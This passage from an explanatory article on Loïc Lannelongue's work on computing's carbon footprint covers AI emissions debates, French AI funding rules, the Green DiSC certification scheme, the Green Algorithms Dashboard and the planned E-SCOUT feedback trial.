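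This confusion supports Lannelongue's call for better disclosure. Under Rule 8, software developers should publish the footprint of what they release. Mistral AI has suggested that AI companies could be required to report the impact of training and the impact of each use separately, which would have settled the question here. Mistral also had to approximate the impact of manufacturing graphics processors, because no reliable inventory exists. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) estimates AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes, and finds that companies often disclose too little to establish even the total impact of their data centres.

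### Whether one person's use matters

Many commentators argue that an individual's use of AI is too small to worry about. Innes (2026) names Andy Masley and Benjamin Todd among them in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*. Mistral's figures support their arithmetic. Generating a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e. Someone who requested 20 such answers a day would emit about 8.3 kg a year, or 0.4% of the 2-tonne personal target that Lannelongue uses.

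Innes accepts this but replies that small amounts add up. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.24 watt-hours each, Google's median for its own text prompts, that comes to 600 megawatt-hours a day. This is only about 0.05% of the electricity that data centres consume, so text chats are a small part of the problem even in aggregate.

The objection is less convincing for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, says that agents need thousands of times more resources than chatbots. The objection also does little to weaken Lannelongue's case about research. He calls for "an element of personal responsibility" among computational scientists, whose decisions can have much larger consequences than a chatbot user's. The 1,000-trait study, run on old software, emits as much as about 15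 million of Mistral's answers.

### Whether cleaner grids will solve the problem

Lannelongue has argued for acting now on emissions from computing and relaxing later if clean electricity makes the issue irrelevant. One objection is that most of data centres' operational emissions would disappear if they ran entirely on low-carbon electricity. "I would love it if it was true – it's just we know it isn't," he told the University of Cambridge in 2023.

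Cleaner electricity also has to keep pace with demand. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes how AI data centres' electricity use is growing rapidly while the carbon intensity of grids falls. Gas generators built on site add emissions that cleaner grids cannot remove. Lannelongue's slides cite a target, in line with the Paris Agreement, of cutting the whole information and communications industry's emissions by 45% between 2020 and 2030.

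New demand for electricity can also slow the grid's move away from fossil fuels. *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* (Welstead, 2026) reports research from the University of Sussex and Central European University that found new renewable power is meeting rising demand instead of displacing fossil fuels. Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, argues that electricity companies are keeping fossil-fuel plants open, and building new ones, because they expect AI to need the power.

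Vanderbauwhede, working independently of Lannelongue's group, modelled the emissions from making and running AI servers under growth scenarios from the International Energy Agency and the consultancy McKinsey. In the model, the growth that the AI industry promotes would raise emissions dramatically. In the worst case, according to the abridged version of the study, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* (2026), AI data centres would use up the global CO2 budget by 2040, and making the servers would cause emissions of the same order as running them.

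The worst case needs careful reading because the abridged version also describes the budget as the one "for 2040", which suggests a single year's allowance, much less than everything the world can still emit. The result also assumes that companies build and use the capacity they are promoting, and Vanderbauwhede openly criticises the AI industry. The finding about embodied emissions matters more for the objection, since clean electricity at a data centre does not reduce the emissions from making its servers.

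### Whether AI saves more than it emits

AI could still reduce emissions overall if it helped other industries cut theirs. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI will speed up innovation in energy, and notes that data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, a share that could reach 3% by 2030. On these numbers, fairly modest savings elsewhere would offset AI's own emissions.

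Those savings are uncertain. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches its conclusion using a combined model of the economy and the climate. Its starting figure for AI's direct impact is probably too high, because it assigns the AI sector 220 million tonnes of CO2 around 2020 based on estimates for all data centres. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) says that most claims of climate benefits concern traditional AI, such as forecasting systems, while it expects most of the harm to come from consumer generative AI. The benefits of traditional AI do not justify generative AI's emissions.

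Lannelongue wrote in 2022 that computing would continue both to cause warming and to help limit it. In his slides, he quotes a test from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, that digital technologies must bring "environmental or societal benefits that outweigh their own emissions". The Royal Society wrote this about technologies developed in pursuit of net zero, so applying it to AI in general extends its scope.

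The test is also hard to apply because societal benefits and tonnes of CO2e have no common unit. And a technology could pass it even if the benefits and the harm fall on different people. Lannelongue raises this problem in the same slides, saying that the populations who suffer most from climate change benefit least from the code and data centres he and his colleagues build.

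## His research group, policy work and certification scheme since 2022

Since his doctorate, Lannelongue has worked increasingly to get researchers, funders and governments to act on carbon footprint estimates like those from the Green Algorithms calculator. He runs a certification scheme and a research group on the subject, and is preparing a trial to test whether showing scientists their emissions changes how they work.

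### Posts and other roles

In April 2022 Lannelongue became a Research Associate in Biomedical Data Science in Cambridge's Department of Public Health and Primary Care, where he continued to work with Inouye. Alongside Green Algorithms, he worked on combining machine learning, genomics and medical imaging to study cardiovascular disease, according to the Software Sustainability Institute. The institute, a British organisation that works to improve research software, made him a Fellow in January 2023. He has used the fellowship to raise awareness of computing's environmental impacts, although the "sustainability" in the institute's name refers to keeping software usable over time.

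He started his own group in the same department at the beginning of 2025. He is now an Assistant Research Professor and leads the Cambridge Sustainable Computing Lab, which builds tools for estimating emissions, develops guidance for researchers and advises funders and governments. The lab draws on physics, biology, environmental science, the humanities and the study of how people use computers.

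He holds several other roles:

- He is a visiting scientist at EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, which maintains public databases for biologists.
- At Jesus College, Cambridge, he is a Bye-Fellow (a type of college fellow) and Director of Studies in Computer Science, responsible for overseeing undergraduates' progress in the subject. Older web pages give his previous title there, Post-Doctoral Associate.
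- He is Champion for Transformational Change at NetDRIVE, a British network of managers, software engineers and academics who want to make the computing infrastructure used for research more sustainable.

Lannelongue has also disclosed a paid role on the advisory board of KSustain IT, a Swedish consultancy that advises large financial institutions on making their computing more sustainable. He joined the board in November 2022 and occasionally advises the company on the science behind its methods.

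### The French rules on AI funding

France has used the Green Algorithms calculator in deciding which AI projects receive public money, first under France 2030, a state investment plan worth 54 billion euros. A 2023 call under the plan, *Démonstrateurs d’IA frugale au service de la transition écologique dans les territoires*, offered 40 million euros over five years for AI that helps local authorities with environmental problems. The AI had to be "frugal", meaning that it uses little energy or data for the task. Applicants had to justify using AI instead of a simpler method, estimate the environmental benefit and use the calculator to estimate the system's energy consumption.

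Two later calls, both from France 2030, had similar requirements. *Accélérer l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle générative dans l’économie* (2024) was for businesses and other organisations adopting generative AI. *Appel à projets des Pionniers de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) funds riskier research and development.

| Call | What applicants must report | Use of Green Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
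| Frugal AI, October 2023 | Energy use, server location and expected environmental benefit | Required for energy use |
| Generative AI, April 2024 | A self-assessment of environmental impact, the method behind it and the country where the servers are | Required for any figure it can calculate |
| AI Pioneers, September 2025 | Energy use and carbon footprint of training and running the model, and scores on six environmental objectives | Optional |

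In June 2024, Lannelongue said in *Tackling the Hidden Costs of Computing* (2024) that all the French government's AI funding calls now used the Green Algorithms tools. Ecolab, the environment ministry's innovation laboratory, counted three such calls by November 2025 (*Webinaire ORTM*, 2025). It had developed the AI version of the calculator with Cambridge. The most recent call still requires estimates but lets applicants choose another method. This helps applicants with better data, such as direct power measurements, but makes applications harder to compare. Ecolab had already found submitted figures hard to compare because they covered different things.

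The rules also give more weight to reporting a footprint than to keeping it small. AI Pioneers has three funding phases, and applicants must apply again for each. In the first, assessors judge how well applicants have prepared to fill in an environmental impact form, and in the third, whether the form is complete. The published criteria set no maximum footprint, although a project that would cause "significant harm" to the environment under EU rules is ineligible. A project with high emissions could therefore meet the environmental criterion by documenting them properly.

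Even so, applicants have to think about emissions before they start, as Lannelongue asks researchers to do in his ten rules. They must also compare their system with a reasonable alternative, so that assessors can see what the extra computing is for. Lannelongue discussed the French experience in a 2025 policy document written with J. Fropier of Ecolab and Even Matencio, who worked on the calculator. The document is about how governments can "include environmental sustainability criteria in national AI funding schemes".

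### The Heidelberg Agreement

Lannelongue has also worked on a broader agreement that covers research funding in general. In May 2024, EMBO, a European organisation that supports life scientists, held a workshop in Heidelberg on how funders could make laboratory research more sustainable. The workshop led to *The Heidelberg Agreement on Environmental Sustainability in Research Funding*, a framework that Weber, Bendiscioli and 18 colleagues, including Lannelongue, published that October.

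The agreement recommends that research funders set ambitious sustainability goals, make sustainability a visible part of their funding schemes, share principles for doing so, and support tools that help researchers reduce their impacts. Fourteen organisations have endorsed it, including the main public research funders of Britain, France and Germany, the Wellcome Trust and the Green Algorithms Initiative. It offers principles and recommendations, so its effect depends on what each funder requires of applicants.

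The Wellcome Trust and Cancer Research UK now require researchers to hold a laboratory sustainability certification to apply for funding, according to the University of Cambridge. Certification schemes already existed for laboratories with chemicals and freezers, but groups that work mainly on computers had no equivalent.

### Green DiSC

Lannelongue addressed this gap with Green DiSC, a certification scheme for the environmental impacts of research computing. In *Announcing Green DiSC, the new Digital Sustainability Certification!*, Lannelongue and Pringle (2024) launched the scheme in June 2024. Lannelongue's team manages it, and the Software Sustainability Institute hosts it.

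Anyone working in research can apply, in any discipline. Research groups and central teams, such as an institution's IT or sustainability staff, have separate criteria. They can apply together, with the central team covering shared infrastructure and each group covering its own work. Lannelongue's July 2026 slides also show a role for research computing providers.

The scheme has three planned levels (Bronze, Silver and Gold) but opened with only Bronze. The first of the Software Sustainability Institute's *Green DiSC* criteria for research groups is to appoint a sustainability representative. The guidance covers training, hardware, data storage and computing infrastructure, according to Research Live's *Greener data science certification open for applications*. It leaves out travel, heating and food waste because other schemes already cover them.

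Certification works as follows:

1. A team enrols and receives a shared folder, the criteria, a contact person and access to a private forum for participants.
2. It has several months to work through the criteria and upload its evidence.
3. It submits its application in one of three rounds a year, in mid-March, mid-July or mid-November.
4. Outside auditors, mostly from other teams in the scheme, review the written application.
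5. The auditors discuss the application with the team in a meeting, which is online for Bronze, and ask about anything unclear.

Each team that takes part agrees to audit others. The Software Sustainability Institute says this keeps participation free and lets teams learn from one another. Auditing each other also gives teams a reason to be lenient, since they need to pass an audit themselves. A professional auditor would be more independent, but someone would have to pay for one.

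Six teams received the first Bronze awards, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Green DiSC helping researchers make computational research more sustainable*. Four were research groups and two were support teams, in fields ranging from cancer research to data science. Another 25 organisations had registered and were working towards certification. Lannelongue says in EPCC's *Green DiSC* that the awards followed more than two years of development and testing. These numbers are small for a scheme open to every discipline, although one organisation can contain many research groups. An award shows that a team has met the criteria, but its emissions may not have fallen.

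The scheme may reach more people through SPARKHub, an open-access platform that EMBO and other funders are developing to help researchers in all disciplines work more sustainably. According to Lannelongue's slides, Green DiSC will supply the platform's digital categories. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, started and funded SPARKHub, according to a handout on the website of DG HochN, a German network for sustainability in higher education.

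### An online community and a conference

Lannelongue also helped build the Environmentally Sustainable Computational Science (ESCS) community, which has an online forum and a monthly newsletter. Green DiSC applicants use the forum to share resources and ask questions.

In May 2026 he co-chaired the first Sustainability Conference for Responsible Research Computing with Rakhi Mahbubani of the Rudjer Boskovic Institute in Croatia. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, hosted it. The programme included energy monitoring, efficient software, rebound effects and ways to change researchers' behaviour. CERN (2026) says the organisers planned to draft a position paper with the participants during the week.

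About 150 people registered for the conference, and just over 60% of them attended in person. A4E's *Sustainability Conference for Responsible Research Computing (SC4RC)* (2026) puts average travel emissions at around 400 kg of CO2e per attendee. The quarter of in-person attendees who flew produced about four-fifths of these emissions, or roughly 1.3 tonnes each. The organisers had offered to pay the difference between a cheap flight and a train ticket, but nobody accepted.

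### The Green Algorithms Dashboard

Researchers who use the online calculator have to enter the details of each job themselves. On a shared cluster, the software that schedules jobs already records most of this information. The Green Algorithms Dashboard uses these records to show researchers their energy use and carbon footprint automatically. EMBL-EBI helped pioneer the idea, and Lannelongue's lab had released a preliminary open-source version by July 2026.

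Kamal, Gil, Turner and Lannelongue explain how the dashboard works in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts*, a workshop volume edited by Ezeani, Friday and colleagues (2026). The staff who run a cluster install the dashboard and choose one of two data sources. It can use the calculator's method to estimate energy use from the running times and core counts in the cluster's logs. Where the hardware records energy directly, it can take those readings from scheduling software such as SLURM. It can also add the energy used by network switches and storage, based on experience at ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputing service.

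Researchers can see their own results and those of the rest of their group, but only totals for other groups and departments. Besides energy and emissions, the dashboard reports processor hours, how much of the requested memory a job used, and how many jobs failed. Researchers can use these figures to identify specific changes, such as requesting less memory for the next job.

Kamal and colleagues present the dashboard as a step towards standard reporting, because existing monitoring systems use different methods at each site. Its flexibility partly works against this aim, because sites can either estimate energy use from logs or measure it. In the wattmeter tests, the calculator's estimates for the larger machines were well below the measured energy use, so a cluster with estimated figures could appear more efficient than one with measured figures, even if both used the same amount of electricity.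 Comparisons over time on one cluster are more reliable if the method stays the same.

### Whether feedback changes behaviour

The dashboard can help reduce emissions only if people respond to it. Sustainable technology researchers call this kind of tool eco-feedback, meaning information about people's behaviour intended to reduce its environmental impact. Critics in the field have repeatedly questioned whether eco-feedback works, and Lannelongue's group shares some of their doubts. In *Using co-design to improve computing carbon calculators*, Bremer, Tavares Smith and colleagues, including Lannelongue (2026), acknowledge that carbon calculators currently lead to limited changes in behaviour and hide their methods and assumptions from users.

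Bremer and colleagues held two online workshops with users of the Green Algorithms calculator and experts in design and environmental assessment. They discussed how to explain the calculations, present the results and suggest what users should do next. At the CERN conference, Kamal (2026) raised similar questions in *Beyond the Dashboard* about what a dashboard should show and to whom.

Earlier studies cannot establish whether feedback works, because many were short and involved small groups of people who probably already cared about the environment. A short study can show that people react to a new display, but not whether they still pay attention months later. A small study can easily miss a modest effect. Motivated volunteers could bias the results in either direction, since they may respond more readily than most people or may already have made the easy changes.

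Unlike people who use less energy at home, researchers who compute less on a shared cluster also don't save money, so a dashboard has to rely on their concern for the environment, their habits or what their colleagues think.

### The E-SCOUT trial

The Environmentally Sustainable Computing User Trial (E-SCOUT) aims to provide better evidence. Lannelongue is running it with Jan van der Scheer and Christina Bremer, with support from the Wellcome Trust and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council. Bremer's background is in cognitive science and human-computer interaction, according to Newnham College's *Christina Bremer*. In September 2026 the three described the trial's design in the volume that Ezeani and colleagues edited, and noted that the protocol was still in progress.

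After a pilot phase, they plan to run the trial for six months in at least six research organisations. It is a cluster randomised trial, in which they will randomly assign whole groups instead of individuals. They currently intend to randomise by department. This makes sense for a dashboard that displays group results, since colleagues in the same department could easily influence one another if only some had access.

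The researchers will measure changes in computing behaviour, environmental attitudes and awareness of computing's impacts. They will combine records from the clusters with interviews about what participants changed, or why they could not change anything. This could help to distinguish people who ignore a dashboard from those who understand it but cannot act on it, perhaps because of a deadline or old software.

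The researchers plan to compare people who use the dashboard alone with people who also receive support. This support could include extra resources, access to the ESCS community, drop-in sessions and a "champion" in the department. They will also collect data on participants' past computing, to compare their behaviour before and during the trial.

They had not yet decided whether to include departments that receive no dashboard. The choice matters because computing use also changes for other reasons, such as a large project ending or a new group arriving. If every department has the dashboard, a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate its effect from these changes. Randomisation would then show the effect of the additional support, but not the effect of the dashboard alone.

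The number of departments also matters, because people in the same department tend to behave alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each department and ρ measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. If 20 departments each supplied 50 researchers and ρ was 0.05, the 1,000 participants would provide about as much information as 290 independent participants. Recruiting people from new departments would therefore improve the trial more than recruiting the same number from existing ones.

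A six-month trial would clearly improve on short studies, but it could not show whether changes last for years. E-SCOUT, as described, also does not test the effect of charging researchers for the energy they use. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, 2026) reports that linking the cost of computing to energy consumption can reduce HPC energy use by 40%. In a survey of 316 HPC users from the same work, 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used (one node-hour is an hour on one machine in the cluster), but only 27% were aware of their energy use, according to the blog of Chameleon, a research computing platform. A dashboard could therefore tell most users something new, but charging for energy may give them a stronger reason to act on it.

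Bremer, van der Scheer and Lannelongue planned to present initial findings from the pilot at the September workshop in Lancaster. They do not appear to have published any results yet.
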